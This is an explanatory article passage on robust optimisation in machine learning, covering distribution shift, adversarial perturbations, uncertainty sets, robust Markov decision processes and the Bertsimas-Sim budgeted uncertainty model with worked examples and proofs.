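# Budgeted robust optimisation, noise-based stability training and conditional value-at-risk: what they guarantee in machine learning

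## What does it mean for a learned system to be robust?

Robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep performing when the conditions of its use differ from those of its training. For example, a tumour detector may be given slides from an unfamiliar hospital, or an image classifier may be given a picture that someone has altered to fool it. Three of the mathematical methods that prepare a system for such changes are budgeted robust optimisation, which comes from operations research; stability training, from deep learning; and the optimisation of conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), from finance. These three share more mathematics than their separate origins suggest, and all differ from ordinary training, which aims to make a model's average error small.

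### Training on an average

A supervised learning system starts from examples: inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, such as images, with their correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$. A loss function $\ell$ assigns a number to each mistake. Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until the average loss is as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

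Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. Developers also keep some examples out of training and compute the average loss on those, called the test error. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) explains that the test error is a good estimate of future error if future data follow the same distribution as the existing data. It does not reliably estimate error on any other distribution.

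One reason is that an average gives rare cases little weight. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and all its errors fall on one group that makes up 1% of patients. If that group grows to 30% of patients, accuracy drops to 70%, although the model has not changed. Gaps between groups can also be large in practice. For *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying changed conditions, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to spot toxic online comments. Its average accuracy was 92.2%, but when they grouped the comments by demographic, accuracy in the worst group was 56.0%.

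A second reason is that a model can reach a low average loss by using the wrong features. Freiesleben and Grote mention a pneumonia detector that relied on confounding details in its X-ray images, such as hooks at the edges. Such a detail lowers the loss as much as a real sign of disease does, as long as the two occur together.

### A new hospital and an altered photograph

A distribution shift is a difference between the probability distributions of the training data and the data met in use. The tumour-detection task in *WILDS* is an example. Its data come from five hospitals, and Koh and colleagues trained networks on data from some of them and tested on data from another. The networks were right 93.2% of the time on unseen slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% of the time on slides from the new hospital. Some of that gap may reflect harder slides at the new hospital, since the two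 figures come from different test data. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. Three algorithms designed to cope with shifts scored between 59.5% and 68.4% there, no better than ordinary training.

Pathologists now have much stronger networks, called foundation models, which developers train on large collections of slides and then adapt to particular tasks. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve of them with older networks. The newer models were more robust, but they too lost accuracy when the test slides were less like the training slides. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) points to a cause. All ten models in that study strongly encoded which hospital a slide came from, through staining and other local practices,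 and their mistakes in classifying cancer types traced back to slides of other types from the same hospital. A later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, which *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises, found none fully robust. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), however, extra training aimed at stain and scanner differences raised a cross-hospital robustness index for every model tested. The gains ranged from 0.048 to 0.366, and the values converged on about 0.9.

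An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, deliberately chosen to make a model err. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture: people can't tell the altered picture from the original, but the network no longer labels it "panda". The classic demonstration is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that year, classified a photograph by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

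Their recipe needs one calculation. If $J(\theta, x, y)$ is the loss on input $x$, its gradient with respect to $x$ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Such tiny steps matter because their effects can add up across many inputs. A model that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $w^\top x$, shows how. Adding $\eta$ changes the sum by $w^\top \eta$. If there are $n$ inputs, the weights have average magnitude $m$, and each step has size $\epsilon$ and the sign of its weight, the change is $\epsilon m n$. With 10,000 pixels, weights of magnitude 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the change is 7. Steps of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of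 about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.07, which is a hundredth as much. A tester who tries random changes will therefore probably miss the weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the weakness on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Steps of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised its error to 99%, although people can still read the digits after changes of that size.

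Newer architectures still have this weakness. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a successful attack on current models that handle both images and text. The attack needs gradients only from the component that processes the image.

### Planning for the worst case

Both kinds of change fit one mathematical frame. The nominal model is the best available estimate of the data, probabilities or parameters, before any allowance for error. Around it one draws an uncertainty set $U$, the collection of alternatives that a decision must withstand. If $c(x, u)$ is the cost of decision $x$ when the truth turns out to be $u$, the robust problem is

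$$\min_{x} \; \max_{u \in U} \; c(x, u).$$

The inner maximum represents an adversary who sees the decision and picks the worst member of the set. The adversary may be a real attacker or just a mathematical device. The outer minimum gives the decision with the smallest worst-case loss.

A delivery robot has three routes to a customer. The columns give its travel time in minutes on a quiet day, a busy day and a day when a street market is in the way, with the nominal probability of each kind of day in brackets.

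| Route | Quiet (0.6) | Busy (0.3) | Market (0.1) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulevard | 6 | 10 | 26 | 9.2 | 26 |
| Park path | 8 | 10 | 16 | 9.4 | 16 |
| Back streets | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10.5 | 12 |

The boulevard has the lower average travel time, but the back streets have the better worst case. Choosing the back streets adds 1.3 minutes to the average. This difference is the price of robustness, the performance one gives up under the nominal model in return for protection.

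The park path is best by neither measure, but it seems a sensible choice, and a different uncertainty set selects it. Suppose the adversary chooses the probabilities of the three kinds of day instead of the day itself, and can make no kind more than twice as likely as in the nominal model. The factor by which an outcome's probability changes is its likelihood ratio, so this set caps the ratio at 2. The adversary does the most harm by doubling the probability of a market day to 0.2 and of a busy day to 0.6, which leaves 0.2 for a quiet day. Average times are then 12.4 minutes by the boulevard, 11.0 by the back streets and 10.8 through the park. With a cap of 1, the average would be the nominal one, and with no cap the adversary could put all the probability on the worst day. Optimisation over such a set of distributions is called distributionally robust optimisation.

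Worst cases of this kind can be informative about real shifts. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes a study of two hospitals that had similar patients but ordered laboratory tests at different rates. Using only the first hospital's data, the researchers estimated a model's accuracy on the worst subsamples of a given size under a change in ordering habits. A subsample containing half the patients makes no patient more than twice as likely, so fixing its size is another way to cap the likelihood ratio. The researchers then compared these estimates with the model's accuracy at the second hospital, which was lower than at the first, and concluded that the estimates gave accurate information about the shift.

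The shape of the set determines which cases a robust solution must guard against. The simplest choice is a box, which gives each uncertain number its own range and allows every combination. Ning and You (2019), in *Optimization under Uncertainty in the Era of Big Data and Deep Learning*, advise against it because it includes the improbable case in which all the numbers reach their highest values together. A planner who prepares for simultaneous jams on every pavement in the city gives up performance for protection that is hardly ever useful. A budget, which limits the adversary's total change, removes such cases from the set.

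Tong and Simoni (2025), in *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots*, used simulations to measure how much time robust routes save in heavy foot traffic and can lose in light traffic. On a small artificial network with heavy foot traffic and many obstacles, the conventional shortest path took on average 60% longer than it would have on an empty pavement. Routes planned with a budgeted uncertainty set reduced this delay to 49%. In light traffic the advantage mostly vanished, and in two of the three light-traffic settings the budgeted routes were slower than the conventional one. In one of these, the delay was 25% rather than 22%. The budget was tuned to the worst congestion, so a planner who expected quieter streets could have chosen a smaller one.

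### The size of a change

For an altered input the natural limit is on the size of the alteration, and there are several ways to measure that. Write the change as a list of numbers $\eta = (\eta_1, \dots, \eta_n)$, one for each pixel. Three measures, or norms, are in common use:

$$\|\eta\|_1 = \sum_i |\eta_i|, \qquad \|\eta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \eta_i^2}, \qquad \|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i|.$$

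The L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, the L2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the L-infinity size is the largest absolute change to any pixel. For the change $(3, -4, 0)$, these sizes are 7, 5 and 4. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) notes that research on attacks mostly uses the L2 and L-infinity sizes.

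In high dimensions, the L1, L2 and L-infinity sizes of a change can differ greatly. Changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.007 gives an L-infinity size of 0.007, an L2 size of 0.7 and an L1 size of 70. Changing one pixel by 0.7 gives a size of 0.7 in all three norms. The two changes have the same L2 size, although the first slightly alters the whole picture and the second greatly alters a single pixel. A guarantee against every L-infinity change of up to 0.007 covers only the first.

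None of the norms measures how different two images look to people. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) acknowledges this limitation in its own definition, which uses L-infinity, and adds that small geometric transformations can also fool a classifier. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly alters its appearance but can change thousands of pixel values considerably, so the shifted image may lie far outside the set. Researchers still use the norms because they are precise and easy to compute with.

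### Decisions in sequence

A robot makes many decisions on one trip, and each affects the next. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action) and costs or rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The most general policies, as Grand-Clément (2026) sets out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, may depend on everything that has happened so far, while the simplest assign one fixed action to each state.

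The robot is at a road crossing, and its customer is on the far side. There are two states, "at the crossing" and "delivered", and two actions, trying to cross the road and taking the footbridge. Trying to cross takes two minutes and succeeds with probability $p$; if it fails, the robot is back where it started. The footbridge takes three minutes and always works. Under the policy "always try to cross", the expected time $T$ satisfies $T = 2 + (1-p)\,T$, because every attempt takes two minutes and the robot has to start again with probability $1-p$. Hence $T = 2/p$.

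Past trips suggest $p = 0.9$, which gives an expected time of about 2.2 minutes, so the nominal choice is to cross. But if the records are few and any $p$ between 0.5 and 0.95 is plausible, the worst-case expected time for crossing is four minutes, and the robust choice is the footbridge. The choice changes at $p = 2/3$. Even in this small model, the expected time does not change in proportion to the error in $p$, because the error applies again at every attempt. With many states, the effect of such errors is much harder to trace, and Grand-Clément warns that a policy that does well under the estimated probabilities may do poorly under others, even close ones.

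The robust version of an MDP puts an uncertainty set around the transition probabilities, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. In the basic model, an adversary, often called Nature, chooses probabilities from the set at the start and cannot change them later, while the policy can react to events as they happen.

### What a guarantee must state

The three methods differ in what they limit. Budgeted robust optimisation uses a budget, usually written Γ, to limit how many parameters may depart from their nominal values at once. Stability training, which penalises a network when noise on its input changes its output, belongs with methods that limit the length of the change to an input. Conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, limits the likelihood ratio.

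A classifier has a fixed margin ε if, whenever it reads an image as a 2, it also reads every image within distance ε as a 2, and likewise for every other label. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that only a classifier that gives the same label to every image can have such a margin, assuming that any realistic image can be morphed into any other through realistic images. If one morphs an image that the classifier reads as a 2 into one that it reads as a 7, in steps shorter than ε, the margin around the first image forces the answer 2 on the second, the margin around the second forces it on the third, and so on to the last, which contradicts the 7. The morphing assumption is plausible for handwritten digits, but it can be disputed, and Hornischer does not try to establish it. If it holds, either the margin has to vary from input to input or the guarantee has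 to be probabilistic. Hornischer considers the first option too weak on its own and the second a promising start.

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation between a target and a modifier. The target is robust to the modifier if changes to the modifier within a stated domain change the target by no more than a stated tolerance. Adding probability to this definition gives four questions to ask about any guarantee.

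1. What may change? It could be the pixels of an image, the travel times in a plan or the probabilities of different kinds of day. Protection against altered pixels need not extend to a new scanner.
2. By how much? The answer needs a unit as well as a number, since a change of 0.7 in L2 can be a film or a dot.
3. What stays true? A classifier's answer may stay the same and still be wrong. For a plan, the guarantee may concern its cost or only whether the plan remains feasible.
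4. With what probability? Some guarantees hold for every member of the uncertainty set. Others can fail with a small probability, and then one has to know where the chance comes in: in the sampling of the training data, in noise added on purpose, or in the events of the trip itself.

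## How does a budget of uncertainty work, and what does it guarantee?

Budgeted robust optimisation grew out of linear programming, the mathematics of choosing the best plan under limits such as a battery's capacity or a factory's stock. A linear programme chooses numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, for example how much to make of each product, so that a weighted sum of them is as small or as large as possible. The limits are constraints of the form

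$$a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + \dots + a_nx_n \le b.$$

The coefficients $a_j$ usually come from measurements or forecasts, so they contain errors. The best plan tends to meet its limits exactly, which leaves no slack to absorb those errors.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, measured how much harm small errors can do. They solved 90 linear programmes from NETLIB, a public library of test problems, and then randomly changed the coefficients that looked like measurements by about 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original optimal plan then broke some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side $b$. For one constraint of the problem PILOT4, the worst combination of errors of this size caused a 450% violation.

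### Full protection and its cost

Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, proposed an early remedy: accept only plans that stay within the limits for every member of an uncertainty set. Suppose each coefficient has a nominal value $a_j$ and can differ from it by at most $\hat a_j$ in either direction. The protected constraint is then

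$$\sum_j a_jx_j + \sum_j \hat a_j|x_j| \le b.$$

The second sum is a reserve large enough to cover the case where every coefficient takes its worst value at once. The uncertainty set is therefore a box, and the problem remains a linear programme.

This reserve can make a design perform worse, as in an antenna example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. They designed an array of 40 rings by choosing a weight for each ring. The signal had to be between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions, and they aimed to minimise the sidelobe level, the strongest signal in the unwanted directions. Real devices can't reproduce the chosen weights exactly, so they simulated each design 100 times with random errors in the weights. They also tried a design based on an ellipsoid instead of the box.

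| Design | Sidelobe level without errors | With errors up to 0.1% | With errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Box | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |
| Ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |

The nominal design is useless in practice. The box design works, but its sidelobes are about 70% stronger than those of the ellipsoidal design, which also withstands the errors. (With 2% errors, the ellipsoidal design did miss the required signal range by up to 0.009, while the box design stayed inside it.)

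The ellipsoid comes from a simple statistical argument. If the errors are random and independent, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of coefficient $j$, then the left-hand side of the constraint has standard deviation $\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2x_j^2}$. A planner can demand a reserve of $\Omega$ standard deviations:

$$\sum_j a_jx_j + \Omega\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2x_j^2} \le b.$$

This is the same as requiring the original constraint to hold for every set of coefficients in a certain ellipsoid around the nominal values. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability of a violation is at most $\exp(-\Omega^2/2)$, or about one in a million for $\Omega = 5.24$. The reserve can be smaller than the box's because it depends on the square root of the sum of squares. For 100 terms that can each be off by 1, that root is 10, while the box needs a reserve of 100.

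The square root also makes the constraint nonlinear. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that the result is a conic quadratic programme, which computers can still solve efficiently. Nonlinearity is a bigger difficulty when the problem includes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a warehouse, because nonlinear problems with such decisions are harder for commercial solvers than linear problems with them (Goldberg, Poss and Shtern, 2025, *Smooth Uncertainty Sets*).

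### A limit on the adversary

Bertsimas and Sim offered a way to reduce the reserve and keep the problem linear in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). They kept Soyster's ranges but limited how much of them the adversary can use at once. Let $z_j$ be the deviation of coefficient $j$ as a fraction of its range, so that it lies between −1 and 1. The budget $\Gamma$, a number between 0 and $n$, requires

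$$\sum_j |z_j| \le \Gamma.$$

The vector of deviations has an L-infinity norm of at most 1 and an L1 norm of at most $\Gamma$. When $\Gamma = 0$, every deviation is zero, and when $\Gamma = n$, the set is Soyster's box.

For a given plan, write $d_j = \hat a_j|x_j|$ for the damage that coefficient $j$ does when it takes its worst value. The protection function is the most damage that the budget can buy:

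$$P(x,\Gamma) = \max_z \Big\{ \sum_j d_jz_j \;:\; \sum_j z_j \le \Gamma,\; 0 \le z_j \le 1 \Big\}.$$

The robust constraint is $\sum_j a_jx_j + P(x,\Gamma) \le b$.

A delivery robot travels along four streets, where crowds can raise its energy use by up to 4, 3, 2 and 1 watt-hours respectively. The adversary uses its budget on the most damaging street first, then on the next, and uses any remaining fraction on the one after that.

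| Budget Γ | Worst case | Reserve needed (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no crowds | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 + 3 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 4 + 3 + half of 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 + 3 + 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 10 |

The first unit of budget adds 4 watt-hours to the reserve, and the last adds only 1. Dividing the protection by Γ gives the average of the Γ largest damages, which is a form of CVaR.

### From a worst case to a linear programme

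The robust constraint contains a maximum, which an ordinary linear programming solver can't handle directly. Bertsimas and Sim removed it using linear programming duality, a standard way to turn a maximum into a minimum.

Fix a plan, and so the damages $d_j$. Choose a number $\lambda \ge 0$, which acts as a price per unit of budget, and numbers $q_j \ge 0$ such that $\lambda + q_j \ge d_j$ for every $j$. Then whatever the adversary does within its budget,

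$$\sum_j d_jz_j \;\le\; \lambda\sum_j z_j + \sum_j q_jz_j \;\le\; \lambda\Gamma + \sum_j q_j.$$

The first step uses $d_j \le \lambda + q_j$, and the second uses the budget and the fact that no $z_j$ exceeds 1. Every valid choice of $\lambda$ and $q$ therefore gives an upper limit on the damage. The duality theorem adds that the lowest of these limits equals the maximum exactly:

$$P(x,\Gamma) = \min_{\lambda,\,q\,\ge\,0} \Big\{ \Gamma\lambda + \sum_j q_j \;:\; \lambda + q_j \ge d_j \text{ for all } j \Big\}.$$

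For the robot with $\Gamma = 2$, setting $\lambda = 3$ gives $q_1 = 1$ and makes the other $q_j$ 0, because only the first damage exceeds $\lambda$, by 1. The limit is $2 \times 3 + 1 = 7$, the same as in the table.

The minimum can now go. If any $\lambda$ and $q$ keep the left-hand side below $b$, then the best ones do too, so it is enough to let the solver look for them along with the plan:

$$\sum_j a_jx_j + \Gamma\lambda + \sum_j q_j \le b, \qquad \lambda + q_j \ge \hat a_jy_j, \qquad -y_j \le x_j \le y_j, \qquad \lambda, q_j, y_j \ge 0.$$

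Here $y_j$ stands in for $|x_j|$. Everything is linear again, at the price of some extra variables and constraints.

Problems with yes-or-no choices benefit even more. Suppose the uncertain numbers are the travel times in a shortest-path problem. Each damage is then either 0 or $\hat a_j$, so the best $\lambda$ is 0 or one of the $\hat a_j$. Each of these at most $n+1$ values gives an ordinary shortest-path problem in which street $j$ takes its nominal time plus any amount by which $\hat a_j$ exceeds $\lambda$. One can solve them all and keep the best answer. Such a shortcut is unusual. If the uncertainty set is instead an arbitrary list of scenarios, all but trivial problems of this kind become NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

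The extra variables can still slow a solver down. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet (2021), in *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization*, compared the budgeted set with one that adds a box and an L1 ball together, which needs fewer variables. The test problem was to decide which of ten facilities to open and how to serve 50 customers whose demand could vary by 20%. The median solution time was 4.8 seconds with the budgeted set and 0.014 seconds with the alternative. But for the same guaranteed level of protection, the budgeted plans had a worst-case cost nearly 10% lower.

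### Two guarantees

The first guarantee doesn't depend on probabilities. The constraint always holds if at most Γ coefficients deviate, by any amount within their ranges. It also holds if more of them deviate, as long as the deviations, each taken as a fraction of its maximum, add up to no more than Γ. This follows from the definition, since the plan has a reserve for the worst such case.

The second guarantee covers the cases in which the deviations exceed the budget. If they are independent, symmetric around zero and never outside their ranges, then

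$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2n}\right).$$

The proof takes four steps. Assume that Γ is a whole number, and count a deviation $z_j$ as positive when it does harm.

1. Let $S$ contain the Γ largest damages. The reserve is at least their sum, so a violation requires $\sum_j d_jz_j > \sum_{j \in S} d_j$.
2. Let $d^*$ be the smallest damage in $S$. Moving the terms of $S$ to the right gives $\sum_{j \notin S} d_jz_j > \sum_{j \in S} d_j(1-z_j)$, and the right-hand side is at least $d^*\sum_{j \in S}(1-z_j)$. Dividing by $d^*$ gives $\sum_j w_jz_j > \Gamma$, where the weights $w_j$ are 1 inside $S$ and $d_j/d^*$, which is at most 1, outside it. (If $d^*$ is 0, no violation is possible.)
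3. For any $t > 0$, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of this event by $e^{-t\Gamma}$ times the expected value of $e^{t\sum_j w_jz_j}$. Independence turns that expected value into a product of $n$ factors, and each factor is at most $e^{t^2/2}$ because the deviations are symmetric and lie between −1 and 1.
4. The bound is now $\exp(-t\Gamma + nt^2/2)$, which is smallest at $t = \Gamma/n$. Substituting this value gives the result.

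Bertsimas and Sim assumed symmetry, but Bertsimas and colleagues later proved the same bound without it. It is enough that each deviation averages zero.

The bound works because independent deviations largely cancel, as random changes to an image's pixels do. Suppose 200 coefficients can each cause up to 1 unit of damage, and each independently lands at the top or bottom of its range with equal probability. All 200 then deviate fully, so the outcome is never inside an uncertainty set with a budget of 34. Yet the constraint holds more than 99% of the time, because the favourable deviations offset most of the harmful ones. The probability that the constraint holds can therefore be far higher than the probability that the data fall inside the uncertainty set.

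With few coefficients there is little cancellation, and the formula is also loose. For the robot with $\Gamma = 2$, it gives a violation probability of at most $e^{-1/2}$, or 61%. If each street is equally likely to be at its busiest or its quietest, the true probability is 2 in 16, or 12.5%, because the extra energy exceeds 7 watt-hours only when the three most damaging streets are all busy. A planner who has already computed a plan can use its actual damages to get a tighter bound. Bertsimas and colleagues derive the bound $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the square of the reserve divided by twice the sum of the squared damages. Here $x = 49/60$, so the bound is 44%.

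### What protection costs

Bertsimas and Sim also derived a sharper bound, roughly the probability that $n$ tosses of a fair coin produce at least Γ more heads than tails. They used it to tabulate the budget that keeps the risk of violation below 1%.

| Uncertain coefficients | Budget Γ | Share of full protection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |

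At this level of risk, the method therefore requires the full budget with five coefficients, but only a sixth of it with 200. The simpler exponential formula would require a budget of 42.9 for 200 coefficients. The required budget grows roughly with the square root of the number of coefficients, so it becomes a smaller share of the full budget as that number rises.

The paper's knapsack problem illustrates the benefit of a smaller budget. The task is to choose from 200 items to maximise their total value while keeping their total weight below a limit. Each weight could differ from its nominal value by up to 10%. The best nominal selection was worth 5,592, and full protection reduced this to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. With $\Gamma = 36.8$ the value was 5,506, a loss of about 1.5%, and the probability of exceeding the weight limit was at most 0.57%.

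In a second experiment, Bertsimas and Sim divided one unit of money among 150 stocks, where a higher expected return came with a wider range of possible returns. The nominal solution put everything into the riskiest stock. Its expected value was 1.200, but the simulated results ranged from 0.911 to 1.489. Full protection put everything into the safest stock, which had an expected value of 1.150 and a range from 1.127 to 1.174. A budget of 20 spread the money over all the stocks, with an expected value of 1.168 and simulated results from 1.125 to 1.223. The minimum was slightly lower than under full protection, but the investor kept more than a third of the extra expected return that the riskiest stock offered over the safest.

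### When deviations move together

The spread portfolio looks safe because the simulated stocks moved independently. The paper's figures imply that the budget of 20 protects a value of about 1.147, with at most a 6% probability of ending below it. If all 150 stocks fell to the bottom of their ranges together, the portfolio would be worth about 1.014. If they always rose and fell together, with equal chances of either, the probability of ending below 1.147 would be 50%.

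The same happens with 200 coefficients that can each do up to 1 unit of damage. With $\Gamma = 33.9$, the plan has a reserve of 33.9. If a common cause sets all the deviations to +1 or all of them to −1, the total damage is 200 or −200, and the constraint fails half the time. Each deviation is still symmetric and bounded, so the constraint fails only because the deviations are no longer independent. Crowds on neighbouring streets can be dependent in this way, since a football match fills all the streets at once.

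Bertsimas and colleagues prove a weaker bound, $\exp(-\Gamma^2/2n^2)$, that holds under any kind of dependence. It is of little help for budgeted sets, because Γ can't exceed $n$ and so the bound never falls below $e^{-1/2}$, or about 61%. A planner who knows nothing about the dependence and needs a low risk must return to full protection or change the shape of the set.

Goldberg and colleagues use a set that gives each parameter a range and also limits the difference between neighbouring parameters, so adjacent road segments can't have very different delays. The set allows a whole district to be congested but excludes jammed streets next to empty ones. The limits can come from physics or expert judgement when data are scarce. In radiotherapy planning, for example, researchers have used such a set for the oxygen levels in a tumour, which affect how it responds to radiation.

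The bound can also fail when the nominal values are wrong, even if the deviations are independent. Suppose conditions change so that each of the 200 deviations averages 0.2 instead of zero. The total damage then averages 40, above the reserve of 33.9, and the constraint fails more than half the time. A distribution shift can easily cause this, because it can move many averages in the same direction.

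The bound also applies to one constraint at a time. With ten constraints and a risk of 1% each, the probability that at least one fails can be as high as 10%, so a planner who wants 1% overall should allow each constraint 0.1%. This sum, called the union bound, can be far above the true probability. For the ten facilities, Bertsimas and colleagues found that the summed bounds exceeded 100% at small budgets. The bounds based on the finished plan were much tighter, partly because facilities that the plan leaves closed can't run out of capacity.

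A larger budget doesn't always give more protection. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh, 2019) studies power grids where the available wind power is uncertain and appears on the right-hand side of the constraints. A grid can absorb only a limited amount of wind power. Beyond that limit, a larger budget adds the cost of unused wind to the computed worst case but doesn't change the plan. The paper's method first finds the part of the uncertainty range that can affect the plan, then protects only against that part.

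### Choosing the set from data

So far we have assumed that the ranges and the budget are known, but in practice a planner is more likely to have records, such as the travel times on every street on $N$ past days. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng, 2026) shows how to turn such records into a budgeted set and how to measure what is lost in the conversion. The set starts from a lower bound for each cost and lets the adversary raise the costs within a budget.

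Two factors compare the budgeted set with the records.

- α is the smallest factor such that, for every case in the budgeted set, some weighted average of the recorded days, multiplied by α, is at least as costly on every street. A large α means that the set contains cases much worse than the records.
- β is the smallest factor such that, for every recorded day, some case in the budgeted set, multiplied by β, is at least as costly on every street. A large β means that the set misses bad days that did occur.

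The planner chooses the route with the lowest worst cost in the budgeted set. This route's cost on its worst recorded day is at most β times its worst cost in the set. The route that is truly best for the records has a worst cost in the set at least as high as the chosen route's, but at most α times its own cost on its worst recorded day. The chosen route's cost on its worst recorded day is therefore at most αβ times the best route's. In the paper's illustration, α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, so the product is 1.56 and the chosen route costs at most 56% more than the best one by this measure. The argument requires costs and decisions that are never negative, but it works for any such problem, so a planner can build the set once and use it for many routes.

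The guarantee depends on the choice of set. Suppose three streets had costs of (1, 1, 0) on one day and (0, 0, 1) on another. The Outer Heuristic, one of the paper's quick methods, takes the lowest and highest recorded cost of each street and then the smallest budget that covers both days, which is 2. The resulting set also contains (1, 0, 1), which is unlike either day, and the guarantee is a factor of 2. A set with lower bounds of (0.5, 0.5, 0), possible increases of 1 on each street and a budget of 1 lowers the factor to 1.5. The costs of the first two streets always moved together in the records, which a budget cannot directly represent.

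Finding the best set is hard. Computing β takes only one linear programme per recorded day, but Fairbrother and colleagues prove that computing α is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the many ways the adversary can divide its budget, and it disappears if either the budget or the number of days is fixed. In tests with three uncertain costs and up to 40 scenarios, their exact method often failed to finish within its two-hour limit. The Outer Heuristic is fast, and its guarantee is never worse than a factor of $N$.

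A factor of $N$ is a weak guarantee when there are a thousand recorded days, but the plans did much better in tests. On 500 artificial datasets with 50 scenarios each, the Outer Heuristic's plans were close to optimal, and many were exactly optimal even though their guarantee allowed for a loss. The correlation between the guarantee, αβ, and the actual loss was only 0.33, so αβ is a poor predictor of the loss. Tests using up to 1,000 scenarios of travel times on Chicago's street network, with 1,318 segments, showed the same pattern.

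The factor αβ applies only to the recorded days and gives no probability for tomorrow. A day worse than any in the records can make the chosen route arbitrarily worse than the best one. Conformal prediction, as described in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026), builds sets in a different way that does give such a probability. It sets some data aside, scores how badly a predictor misses each of these cases, and makes the set large enough to cover a chosen share of the scores. The set then contains the next outcome with at least the chosen probability, say 95%, whatever the distribution. This requires the old and new data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the city closes a bridge tomorrow, the data are no longer exchangeable and the 95% no longer applies.

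## What happens when a predictor is trained against a budgeted adversary?

In machine learning, the adversary can change a predictor's inputs rather than the costs or coefficients it changes in a budgeted plan. Training is then a search for the parameters that perform best under the worst change the budget allows.

### The worst case for a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes the score $w^\top x + b$ and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the correct label is $y$, the margin $y(w^\top x + b)$ is positive when the answer is right. Suppose an adversary can make any change whose L-infinity size is at most $\epsilon$. As with the weighted sum of pixels earlier, the worst change moves every feature by the full $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. Feature $j$ then takes $\epsilon|w_j|$ off the margin, which is the most it can, so the worst-case margin is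 exactly

$$y(w^\top x + b) - \epsilon\sum_j |w_j| = y(w^\top x + b) - \epsilon\|w\|_1.$$

For $w = (3, -0.5, 0.5)$, $b = 0$ and an input $x = (1, -1, 1)$ with label +1, the margin is 4 and the L1 norm of the weights is also 4. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the adversary can reduce the margin by 0.4, to 3.6.

Other budgets lead to other norms. An input change of L2 length $\epsilon$ can shift the score by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, about 0.31 here, and a change of L1 size $\epsilon$ can shift it by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest absolute weight, or 0.3. The budget Γ gives cases between L1 and L-infinity. If each feature can move by at most $\epsilon$ and all the moves together by at most $\Gamma\epsilon$, the largest possible shift is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the Γ largest absolute weights. Norton, Takeda and Mafusalov (2017), in *Optimistic Robust Optimization with Applications to Machine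 Learning*, call this sum the largest-k norm.

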